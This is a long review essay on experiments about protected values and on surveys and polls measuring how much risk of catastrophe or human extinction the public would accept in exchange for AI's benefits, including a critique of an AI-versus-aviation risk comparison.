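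People who approve a risk of one in 10 million may be treating it as zero rather than giving up their rule, as Baron and Leshner point out. In that case the rule is still absolute but only applies above some level of risk, which is the threshold version that Huemer describes. To test this, Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that varied both the probability of a harm and its amount, from 1 dolphin or forest clearance to 125. If people follow an absolute rule and only round small chances down to zero, the amount should make no difference. But the amount did affect participants' answers about protected values, and the effect was not significantly different from the effect on their answers about other values. Participants accepted a one in 10 million chance of a single instance of harm more than half the time. The main comparison included only 29 people, so it could easily have missed a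 moderate difference.

The design of both experiments probably encouraged flexibility. Participants saw 16 combinations listed from the lowest risk up, which suggests that the numbers should matter. The software also rejected their answers, or asked for new ones, if they rated a worse combination above a better one. Participants could still refuse every combination, but this check would have made careless answers look like sensitivity to risk. The order of the questions also mattered. In the second experiment, people accepted 36% of the harms that violated their protected values if they rated the list first, but only 18% if they stated their values first.

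The 1% risk in the Australian survey lies between one in 1,000 and one in 10. At both of those levels, people with protected values approved the wheat less than 10% of the time, though many of them would have approved it at one in 10 million. A survey about human extinction might have to include even smaller risks than Baron and Leshner used to find such people.

### A duty to act

Baron's group usually treated protected values as prohibitions. Tanner and Medin doubted this, because people who care about the environment on moral grounds tend to act on that concern. They also thought that questions like the one about the dam were more likely to show omission bias than a bias toward action. Any answer below 20 species counts as omission bias, while a bias toward action would show up only if someone were willing to kill more than 20 species to save 20, which hardly anyone would say.

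In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004), Tanner and Medin therefore gave 78 students choices in which acting and doing nothing were equally good on average. They adapted a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the adapted form, for example, acting saves 200 people for certain, while doing nothing gives a one-third chance that all 600 survive and a two-thirds chance that nobody does. The average number saved is 200 either way. The students faced four environmental versions of the problem, including one about contaminated drinking water. In some versions, acting was the gamble and doing nothing had the certain result.

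Students with three or four protected values chose to act in 66% of cases, compared with 45% for those with at most one. This is the opposite of omission bias. When they explained their choices, students with many protected values were more likely to mention a duty to act, but no more likely to mention a prohibition.

Tanner and Medin also varied whether the problem described lives saved or lives lost. Most people prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about lives lost, even though the numbers are identical. Students with few protected values showed this framing effect strongly. When the problem described lives saved, they chose action 69% of the time if it brought the certain result, but only 13% if it was the gamble. When it described lives lost, they chose action 31% of the time if it brought the certain result and 69% if it was the gamble.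 Students with many protected values were more consistent on this test, preferring action in every version and choosing it between 56% and 80% of the time.

However, Tanner and Medin measured protected values in an unusual way. Their participants had a protected value if they agreed that people should take an action "no matter how small the benefits." Someone who agrees with that already believes in an absolute duty to act, so their choice to act is not surprising. The usual question identifies people with an absolute prohibition, who may be different people or have a different rule in mind. The groups were also small. Only 21 students had few protected values, and they were divided among four versions of the problem, so a handful of answers could change those percentages substantially.

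Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, replied that absolute duties to act are fairly rare because they could create infinite obligations. A person can obey a rule against felling forests by doing nothing, but could never finish saving every forest. They also replicated the link between protected values and omission bias. Their argument explains why prohibitions might be more common than duties to act, but people can still feel a duty to protect something in a particular emergency, as in Tanner and Medin's scenarios.

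The two sides may also have contrasted rules and results too sharply. In *Influence of deontological versus consequentialist orientations on act choices and framing effects*, Tanner, Medin and Iliev (2007) asked 248 German-speaking internet users which reasons mattered for their choices. People who stressed duty were more likely to act, and people who stressed consequences tended to show larger framing effects. But how much someone stressed duty was almost uncorrelated with how much they stressed consequences, so many people evidently cared about both.

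### Two ways of asking about the same dam

If people care about both, the wording of a question may determine which concern they focus on. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices*, tested this in 2007 with 74 students and three of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, including the dam. Half the students answered Ritov and Baron's original questions. The other half answered questions modelled on a vaccination study by Connolly and Reb, who had found no omission bias.

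| | Ritov and Baron's method | Method based on Connolly and Reb |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of opening the dam | 2 species | "Some species" |
| Questions | Would you open it? What is the largest number of species you would lose by opening it? | Would you open it if it killed 2 species? 6? 10? 14? 18? |
| Score | Largest number given, divided by 20 | Largest number accepted, divided by 20 |
| Correlation of score with number of protected values | −0.57 | +0.38 |

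Students with more protected values would sacrifice fewer species to save the 20 under the first method, but more under the second. Only values related to the scenarios had a clear effect. Those on unrelated subjects, such as late abortion or jailing people for their political views, were not reliably connected with the scores, so students with low scores did not simply like rules.

Bartels and Medin attribute the reversal to attention. The first method has people decide whether to do harm at all, which draws attention to the difference between causing no extinctions and causing some. The second presents a series of possible losses, which implies that some trade is reasonable and draws attention to how many species would survive. In a comparison they borrow from Kahneman, a person may be unwilling to sell a family heirloom at any price, but once they decide to sell it, the same respect for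 it may make them insist on the best price they can get.

In a footnote, Bartels and Medin mention another possible reading of the second result, which they credit to Baron. A student who says yes at every level gets the highest score, whether they have compared the numbers or just believe that one must do something to save the 20 species. Some of the apparent attention to quantity could therefore be the duty to act that Tanner and Medin found. Under either reading, people with protected values seemed to follow a prohibition strictly when tested with one method, but seemed the most determined to save species when tested with the other.

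Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, found omission bias again with methods they considered appropriate, so the vaccination study does not show that the bias is an illusion. Some of their participants had a bias toward action instead, but they argue that omission bias deserves concern even if only a substantial minority of people have it. They also suggest that people object more to causing harm directly than to acting as such. That could matter if a risky technology killed people, because its developers would have built it but would not have intended the deaths.

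The form of the question also affects how firmly people stick to a refusal. Poliquin (2010), in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, asked 76 people about actions such as dumping factory waste in a river, then gave them specific trades. They contradicted an earlier absolute refusal 17% of the time when they only had to accept or reject a trade, such as 100 jobs to save 4 species, but only 3% of the time when they had to name the amount that would make the trade acceptable. Poliquin suggests that the second task reminded them of their values, because its instructions told them what to enter if the trade was never acceptable.

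People's judgments also depend on what they have just read. Iliev and colleagues describe an experiment with moral dilemmas, such as whether a prisoner should kill a fellow hostage to save others. Participants who began with gruesome descriptions were later more willing to approve harmful acts in plainer stories. Those who began with stories in which the act would do enormous good were less willing to approve it later, when it would do less. They seem to have judged each case partly by comparison with the previous ones. Survey answers might therefore differ depending on whether questions about nuclear war come before or after questions about AI.

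### From forests to human extinction

In these experiments, many people who said "never" would accept a small enough risk or a trade of like for like, so the word cannot be taken to mean that they place infinite value on something. But it is not empty either, since many people still refused after a search for exceptions, and even at a risk of one in 10 million, and protected values predicted other judgments in three countries. The experiments do not yield a single figure for how many people are absolutists, because the figure depends so much on the question.

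Most of the participants in these experiments were students, and none of the questions concerned the death of everyone. Most concerned forests, wild species, discrimination or limited numbers of deaths. If everyone on Earth ate the wheat that kills one eater in a million, about 8,000 people would die. Poliquin's questions about a nuclear bomb involved up to 525,000 civilians, less than one in 10,000 of the people now alive.

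Human extinction also lacks some of the features that made people flexible. People most often made exceptions when losing a few species or lives would save more. There is only one humanity, so a similar trade is possible only if a technology that might cause extinction also reduces the risk of extinction from something else. A country that loses one forest can change its policy before it loses the next, but a policy with a one in 1,000 risk of extinction every year would have almost a 10% chance of ending humanity within a century, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Absolute answers about the wheat were more common for deaths than for stomach aches, so one might expect them to be even more common, and harder to change, for human extinction.

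## How bad do people think human extinction would be?

We should expect people to refuse a risk of extinction more firmly than a risk to forests only if they think extinction would be a far greater loss. Most people do at least say that extinction would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans chose "bad" over "not bad". On scales from 1 to 7, respondents gave an average of 6.01 for how strongly they felt that people need to prevent extinction, and 5.69 for whether people have a moral obligation to do so.

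The other 22% did not call the end of humanity bad. Some of them may have imagined people dying out gradually and peacefully. Others may look forward to the end of the world. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited people of various religions, so the share may differ for the whole country. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see the end more positively than nonreligious people did, as a step toward something better, but people who expect God to remake the world are not imagining human extinction.

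### Parfit's three outcomes

People can think extinction is very bad without thinking it is different in kind from other disasters. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% dead was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dead, even though the latter involves far more deaths, because killing the last 1% would also end everything that could have come afterward. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

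Parfit thought the difference between 99% dead and everyone dead was greater than the difference between peace and 99% dead, and he expected two very different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would object to the loss of all the happy lives still to come. Others, who care less about that sum than about science, art and progress toward a just world, would regret the loss of what future centuries might have achieved. But Parfit predicted that most people would think the difference between peace and 99% dead was greater.

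Schubert and his co-authors were the first to test this prediction. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and everyone's death last were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Schubert and his co-authors count people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

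Each participant read one of several versions. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
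| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit's prediction was right for all three groups in the plain version. With about 8 billion people alive, the catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion. Anyone who only counted deaths would give the same answer as the majority.

These percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order. In the plain version, that was 17% of the British participants and about a third of the students. Counting the excluded British participants as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the figures to 19% for the plain version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the happy future, but the differences between versions remain large.

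The majority may not be mistaken, either. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Finneron-Burns concludes that extinction could be wrong because existing people would suffer, die or be traumatised, but not because civilization would end or millions of people would never be born. Someone who agrees has little reason to think the last 20% of deaths matter more than the first 80%.

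### Are people thinking only of the victims?

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the immediate deaths in a catastrophe because they feel strongly for the victims. If so, people should pay more attention to the loss of the future when they feel less for the victims, or when nobody dies. The results from the zebra version support this in both countries. Those from the sterility version support it in Britain, but in the United States the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

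The zebra and sterility versions also change other things. People are used to thinking of animals as species, and many conservation campaigns ask them to save the zebra or the panda rather than a particular animal. They may care about humans mainly as individuals and zebras mainly as a species, in which case the last zebras would matter more for reasons that have little to do with sympathy. Universal sterility would also hurt people already alive. The last generation would age with nobody younger to grow food or staff hospitals, so a respondent could think going from 80% to 100% sterile is especially bad without caring about later generations.

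The reminder dealt with the future more directly, by pointing out that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed 80% of people and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In both countries, this more than doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Perhaps they had not thought about the future until then. But some may have assumed that humanity would never recover from the lesser catastrophe either, in which case extinction would be little worse, and the reminder corrected that assumption. It also showed participants, partly in bold type, what the researchers wanted them to consider, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

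### Do people expect a future worth saving?

People who expect a grim future have less reason to mind extinction. When Schubert's team asked the 183 Americans what the world would be like if humanity survived, their average answer was 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as today. Those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, and the correlation of 0.51 is fairly strong for survey answers of this kind.

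In the happy-future version, humanity goes on for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, and most participants in all three groups found extinction uniquely bad. Few people expect such a future, so the result shows how they would judge extinction if they did. Participants also read that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some may have responded to those details more than to the happy future.

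Happiness doesn't seem to be the only thing people value in the future. The 183 Americans were close to neutral, at 4.45 out of 7, on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a world of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years to a world of 1 billion people at a time lasting 300 years. Both worlds had 300 billion years of human life and the same total number of equally happy people. This suggests that people want humanity to continue for its own sake, though some may just have disliked an end only 300 years away.

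Coleman's group suspects that people find their own lives more meaningful if they know humanity will last a long time. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), an older report of five studies, gives this idea some indirect support. People who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article predicting the end of humanity. But thinking about symbolic immortality made these believers more resistant to such predictions. Symbolic immortality usually means living on through one's children or work, which requires other people to survive. However, these experiments measured how people reacted to a prediction, not how bad they thought extinction would be.

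### Would more thought change their answers?

Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. In both countries, people with higher scores were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The link was weak in the American sample, with an odds ratio of 1.2 (1 would mean no link). These results don't show that reflection changed anyone's mind, since high scorers may differ from others in education or in what they have read.

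People who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause gave very different answers. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the plain version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. They have probably thought about extinction more than most people. But the researchers recruited them through a newsletter and social media groups connected with existential risk and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Thinking about the subject may have led them to Parfit's view, or they may have joined these groups because they already held it.

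Many other people have hardly considered the subject. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, 49 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Schubert (2019) gives this lack of thought as one reason people's judgments about extinction may be relatively unstable, in a blog post about the three-outcome experiments that is also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*.

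Their estimates of the risk are also unstable. According to the 2018 survey's report, two earlier American surveys with identical wording, each of more than 200 people, produced median estimates of 1% and 0.00001% for extinction within 50 years. The median in the 2018 survey was 5% for extinction from any cause within 100 years. The research group Rethink Priorities reports a median of about 15% from another American survey for extinction caused by AI alone before 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%. AI alone can't be more likely to cause extinction than all causes together. The two surveys asked different people at different times, but the gap is so large that most respondents probably didn't have a settled figure in mind.

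### One priority among several

*How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction than it does now, but they ranked prevention as only one of several important issues. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but participants said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention should become the highest priority.

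Lack of reflection does not explain this result well, because Coleman and his co-authors gave people reasons to rethink their priorities and had little success in changing them. A short reminder changed many people's answers about Parfit's three outcomes, so people's views on how bad extinction is may be easier to shift than their views on what to do about it. That would make sense if people doubt that more money would reduce the risk, or feel that hungry or sick people have a stronger claim on help now.

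The results of the 2018 survey were similar. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median respondent thought the government gave preventing extinction a priority of 2.5 and should give it 6.2. Only 36 of the 395 respondents chose 10, meaning it should be the government's top priority. People who thought extinction more likely wanted only slightly more done about it, with correlations of less than 0.2. A commenter pointed out that people might also want more attention given to education or health care if surveyed about those. The 183 Americans in Schubert's first study did rate work on extinction risk as more important to fund than other areas of government, at 5.43 out of 7. But they were answering a series of questions about extinction, which may have made it seem more pressing than usual.

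Support for preparing for disasters is broad when respondents don't have to give anything up. In *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025), 66% of 1,012 New Zealanders wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60% supported a dedicated agency to monitor such risks. Few people opposed either idea, but about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Planning for a nuclear war that most New Zealanders might survive is also different from preventing extinction.

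Campaigners have found it hard to turn agreement into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement on AI, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Better evidence on priorities may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, an American research project running until 2028. Its surveys will cover what people think about giving up work on other global problems, such as basic needs, to deal with extinction risks.

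People can treat human survival as a protected value and still give only modest priority to preventing extinction, because they can oppose gambling with human survival without feeling obliged to spend heavily on protecting it. The 30% figure is evidence that people do not feel a duty to prevent extinction whatever the sacrifice. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would let someone risk extinction for a benefit.

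A person can refuse such a gamble without finding extinction uniquely bad. If they think nobody should risk billions of lives for gain, they will turn down a 1% chance of killing 80% of humanity as firmly as a 1% chance of killing everyone. They want to protect people's lives, and the survival of the species may add little to their objection. A follower of Parfit, by contrast, might accept a technology with a 1% risk of extinction if it removed a 2% risk of extinction from something else.

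## How much risk of catastrophe would people accept for the benefits of AI?

People considering Parfit's three outcomes compare disasters, but they are offered nothing in return for risking one. Some surveys about AI do offer benefits, including the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), in which about half of the 933 Australians refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life. Researchers at the University of Queensland ran SARA and compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). SARA also asked about delaying AI, and several American polls from 2026 asked people to weigh caution against losing benefits or China taking the lead. People's answers vary a great deal depending on what they would have to give up.

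### What the Australians were willing to give up

According to Noetel, 80% of the respondents would support a 10-year delay in developing advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. A 40-year-old would be 90 by the end of that delay, so many people in that majority would never see the benefits. They may put the safety of later generations first, or they may not expect AI to do much for them and so would lose little by waiting.

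People can support a delay whether or not they hold an absolute value. Those who weigh gains against losses may think that removing nine tenths of the risk is worth a ten-year wait. Those who find any risk unacceptable may still prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, without agreeing to take the remaining 0.5% after the ten years. The strictest of them may be among the 20% who did not support the delay, because they don't want anyone to build the technology at all.

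The question about a 1% risk is more revealing, but Noetel's article gives the result without the exact wording or answer options. If respondents could only accept or refuse a 1% risk, some who refused might have accepted 0.5%. If they instead chose the highest risk they would accept from a list that included zero, the full results would show how many would accept no risk.

The meaning of "catastrophic" matters even more. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a later study of 272 AI experts' opinions, which Noetel co-wrote and in which a little over a million deaths were enough to count as a catastrophe. A 1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, whereas a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million. SARA may have used a different definition, and respondents may have had their own idea of a catastrophe.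 If many of them imagined a disaster that most people survive, more than half of respondents would probably refuse the same odds of extinction.

About half of the respondents would not tolerate a 1% risk in exchange for those two benefits, and the rest either would or were undecided. This supports a weaker claim than Noetel's conclusion that even the lowest expert estimate of the danger, about 2% by 2100, is far above what the public will tolerate.

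Noetel's article also argues for mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and disputes the view of Australia's Productivity Commission, an economic advisory body, that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. After the previous round of the survey, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) also called for stronger government action. This advocacy does not make the figures wrong, and the 1% question hardly seems slanted towards refusal, since it offers about as large a benefit as anyone could plausibly promise. But researchers also choose how to present their results, and Noetel's article gives most prominence to a comparison with flying.

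### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel writes that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that. The article does not set out the calculation, but a reader can reconstruct most of it by working backwards:

1. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and a passenger's risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight.
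2. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year. Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which comes to the same number if each plane carries about 330 people.
3. Over the 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million.
4. The lowest estimate from expert forecasters is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. That is equivalent to 45 million deaths on average if the catastrophe kills 2.25 billion people, or about 28% of everyone alive.

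Noetel adds that the risk is 30,000 times higher by AI experts' estimates, but the article does not link this figure to a particular estimate. With a 12% chance of catastrophe, the top of the expert forecasters' range, the same steps imply a catastrophe that kills about 35% of people. With a 25% chance, the highest estimate from AI researchers and company chief executives, they imply one that kills about 17%. Both death tolls are below half, possibly because the researchers averaged over disasters of different sizes, some of which would kill everyone and others far fewer, but this is a guess about their method.

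If the reconstruction is right, the figure of 4,000 comes from comparing two numbers of deaths per year, which is a fair but limited comparison. But the article also gives a risk per flight and a risk by 2100, and readers who combine those will get very different results. The table assumes a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 throughout.

| Risk from AI | Risk from flying | AI risk divided by flying risk |
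|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100: 2% | Chance of death on one flight: 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe in one year: 1 in 3,750 | Chance of death on one flight: 1 in 30 million | 8,000 |
| Average deaths a year if a catastrophe kills everyone: 2.1 million | Deaths a year: 150 | 14,000 |
| Average deaths a year if it kills 28% of people: 600,000 | Deaths a year: 150 | 4,000 |
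| Average deaths a year if it kills 1 million people: 267 | Deaths a year: 150 | 1.8 |

Comparing the risk from 75 years of AI with the risk from a few hours in the air means little, because people would be exposed to AI for far longer than one flight. Even a comparison of deaths per year depends almost entirely on how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. AI would be less than twice as dangerous as flying if a catastrophe killed a million people, the lower limit in the 2026 expert study, but 14,000 times as dangerous if it caused extinction.

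The 150 deaths a year are also averaged over the whole world's population, including people who never fly. Someone who takes 50 flights a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 600,000 from flying. Under the assumptions behind the figure of 4,000, that person's yearly risk from an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 13,000, which is still much higher, but by a factor of roughly 45 rather than 4,000.

The 2% is also a judgment about something that has never happened, whereas planes crash often enough for anyone to check the death rate against the record. If the forecasters are right, there is a 98% chance that no such catastrophe occurs by 2100. Humanity would survive a steady 600,000 deaths a year, so anyone who finds extinction uniquely bad will think the comparison understates the danger.

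It is also unclear what respondents had in mind when they asked for AI to be as safe as flying. Many may have pictured a self-driving car or a program that reads medical scans, and wanted regulators to test such products as strictly as aircraft. The survey results suggest that people did not apply the aviation standard literally to catastrophic risk. If 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as flying and only half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, then at least 44% wanted that level of safety but did not refuse the risk.

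Aviation has a numerical standard, a failure rate of one in a billion, set by expert consensus. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, points out that no major jurisdiction has chosen an acceptable failure rate for AI. It calls for structured public deliberation to choose one, partly because AI is taking on tasks, such as emergency response, that have no accident record.

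### How answers change when caution has a price

People can say they expect AI to be safe without giving anything up, but some American pollsters have asked them to choose between safety and something else they might want. The research company Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

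The poll also asked how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. 63% thought it at least moderate, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". At least 15% of the sample therefore saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause, even if everyone who wanted a pause was among the 63%. If they meant their answers literally, they seem to tolerate a much higher risk than the 1% that half of the Australians refused. But some of them may have been undecided or may have thought that a pause would not work. People may also call a risk "moderate" without believing in it enough to act on it.

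Calling AI "good enough" makes a pause sound like a small sacrifice, since people would keep the systems they already have, but answers still differed by party. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favoured a pause over further development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Only 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Harris voters, so their answers may reflect a lower estimate of the danger as well as a different view of the trade-off.

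Caution is more popular when a poll question mentions no downside. In the same week, *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that respondents prioritised safety over innovation by 76% to 12%, and Republicans did so by 73% to 18%. An earlier poll, reported in *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), gave Trump voters the option of prioritising safe and well-regulated AI "even if that means China develops faster". Among those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, 42% chose this and 42% did not, while 54% of his other voters chose it. These groups are not the same as Republicans in general, and the polls are months apart, but the difference is large.

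It also matters whether pollsters tell respondents that caution could mean falling behind, or only that speed has an advantage. In an undated Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents could choose the careful approach without agreeing to fall behind. Politico's poll mentioned falling behind explicitly, and Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes its finding that respondents were split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind is acceptable.

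People who refuse to fall behind China may think that a Chinese lead would put American lives at risk. If so, they face a tragic choice between risks to human life rather than a taboo trade that accepts a risk of extinction for profit or convenience. They may also expect China to build the same dangerous systems anyway, so that slowing down at home would give up the lead without making anyone safer. A joint slowdown would avoid both problems. But when Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, 51% said yes and 49% preferred to act independently.

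Poll results also depend on which answers are available. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, so some who wanted to slow development probably chose the pause as the closer option. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) directly shows the effect of removing a middle option. It draws on an Australian survey of 2,010 people by Talbot Mills Research for a campaign in favour of AI regulation. Respondents preferred "balanced" rules when they could choose them, but 69% chose strict rules when that option was removed.

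The preference for slowing over stopping is some evidence that zero tolerance for the risk is not widespread. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, and accepts no chance of it, should want development to stop until the danger is gone. But people who want to slow down may believe extra time would remove the danger completely, or may see slowing as the moderate answer.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans held that view in a poll by the research centre AP-NORC. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them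 very important, so their ratings suggest an order of priority but not how much of one goal they would give up for another.

Worry is even weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept, because people can worry about a risk and still take it, as a patient may when agreeing to an operation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The share of people who say they believe in the danger also varies with the question. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of Australians said, when asked directly, that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), only 9% of British adults mentioned AI when asked, without prompting,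 to list the three most likely causes of extinction.

### What a refusal at 1% leaves open

A person who turns down a 1% risk may simply think the benefits don't justify it. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said that the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Someone who refuses because of this comparison doesn't need a protected value to do so, and would accept if the benefits grew or the risks shrank enough.

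Other people may refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe because they avoid risks in general, just as they avoid risky investments. *Support for AI Development* (2024) used a standard question about people's general willingness to take risks, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Each additional point was associated with an increase of about 0.2 points in agreement that AI should be developed further, or about two points between the least and the most willing. However, the study measured general support for AI rather than answers to a gamble, and people who like risk may also expect more from new technology.

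Many refusals that look principled could also come from doubts about the benefit. SARA's question combined two promises, and people could doubt either one. Someone may believe that AI will lead to better medicines but not that it can solve climate change, which depends partly on what governments do. Others may not want 20 more years of life, especially if they imagine spending them in a nursing home. Respondents may discount the benefit even when they are told to assume it is certain. In the wheat experiment, people who had given absolute answers were much less willing to approve even the smallest risk when the benefit was uncertain.

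The stated risk can be just as hard to believe. Respondents who have heard an expert estimate of 10% may think 1% is too low and answer as if the real figure were higher. Others may never have taken the danger seriously, and may accept 1% because they treat it as zero. Both groups are judging a different risk from the one the researchers stated. Researchers could detect this by asking respondents afterwards what they thought the real risk would be.

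The number can also serve as an anchor, pulling people's estimates towards it. A respondent who sees only the 1% figure may take it as the researchers' idea of a small risk. 1% will seem low after a question that mentions 5%, but enormous after one that mentions one in 30 million. SARA asked about both delays and aviation, so the order of its questions could have affected the answers.

Surveys of AI researchers do not necessarily show how much risk people would accept. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77% of the AI experts in one survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These are beliefs about how dangerous AI is, which do not determine how much danger a person would accept. A researcher who estimates a 10% chance of disaster might think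 the benefits are worth it, while another who estimates a one-in-a-million chance might think even that is too high.

### Lowering the risk step by step

To find out whether a refusal is absolute, researchers have to keep lowering the risk. Suppose they ask people whether they would allow a technology that would certainly give everyone 20 more years of healthy life, but had a 1% risk of killing every human being. Those who refuse get the same offer at a risk of one in 1,000, then one in 10,000, and so on down to one in a billion. The risk at which a person changes from no to yes roughly measures how bad they think extinction is compared with how good they think the benefit is.

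For someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities, the calculation is simple. Let G be the value of the benefit, L the loss from extinction and p the risk at which the person finds the offer neither good nor bad. Then:

p × L = (1 − p) × G, so L / G = (1 − p) / p

At a 1% risk of extinction, the benefit is 99 times as likely as extinction, and at a risk of one in 1,000 it is 999 times as likely. A person who refuses the first risk but accepts the second therefore thinks extinction is between 99 and 999 times as bad as the benefit is good. Someone who refuses a risk of one in a million but accepts one in 10 million thinks it is between about a million and 10 million times as bad. Both people would refuse a 1% risk, so a question about that risk alone would not distinguish them.

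Answers depend greatly on how small a risk people are asked about. In the wheat experiment, nearly all the absolute answers would have looked firm if Baron and Leshner had stopped at a one in 10 risk, but many changed at one in 10 million. We can't infer from this how many of the Australians would change their answers, since extinction is far worse than anything the wheat could do, but it shows how much asking about only one high risk can mislead.

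The way people enter their answers can also make them look like absolutists when they are not. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, using a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%. If a survey used that slider to ask for the highest risk people would accept, someone willing to accept one in 1,000 would have to choose between 0% and 1%. They would probably leave it at 0%, which would look the same as refusing any risk. Respondents therefore need a way to give very small answers, such as a list of odds with familiar comparisons.

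Even with a good list, many people have no feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, and may treat both as zero. A survey about AI could check for this by varying the amount of harm, as Baron and Leshner did. It could ask some people about a disaster that kills a million and others about one that kills everyone, at the same tiny odds. If the number of deaths still affects the answers, people have not rounded the risk down to zero.

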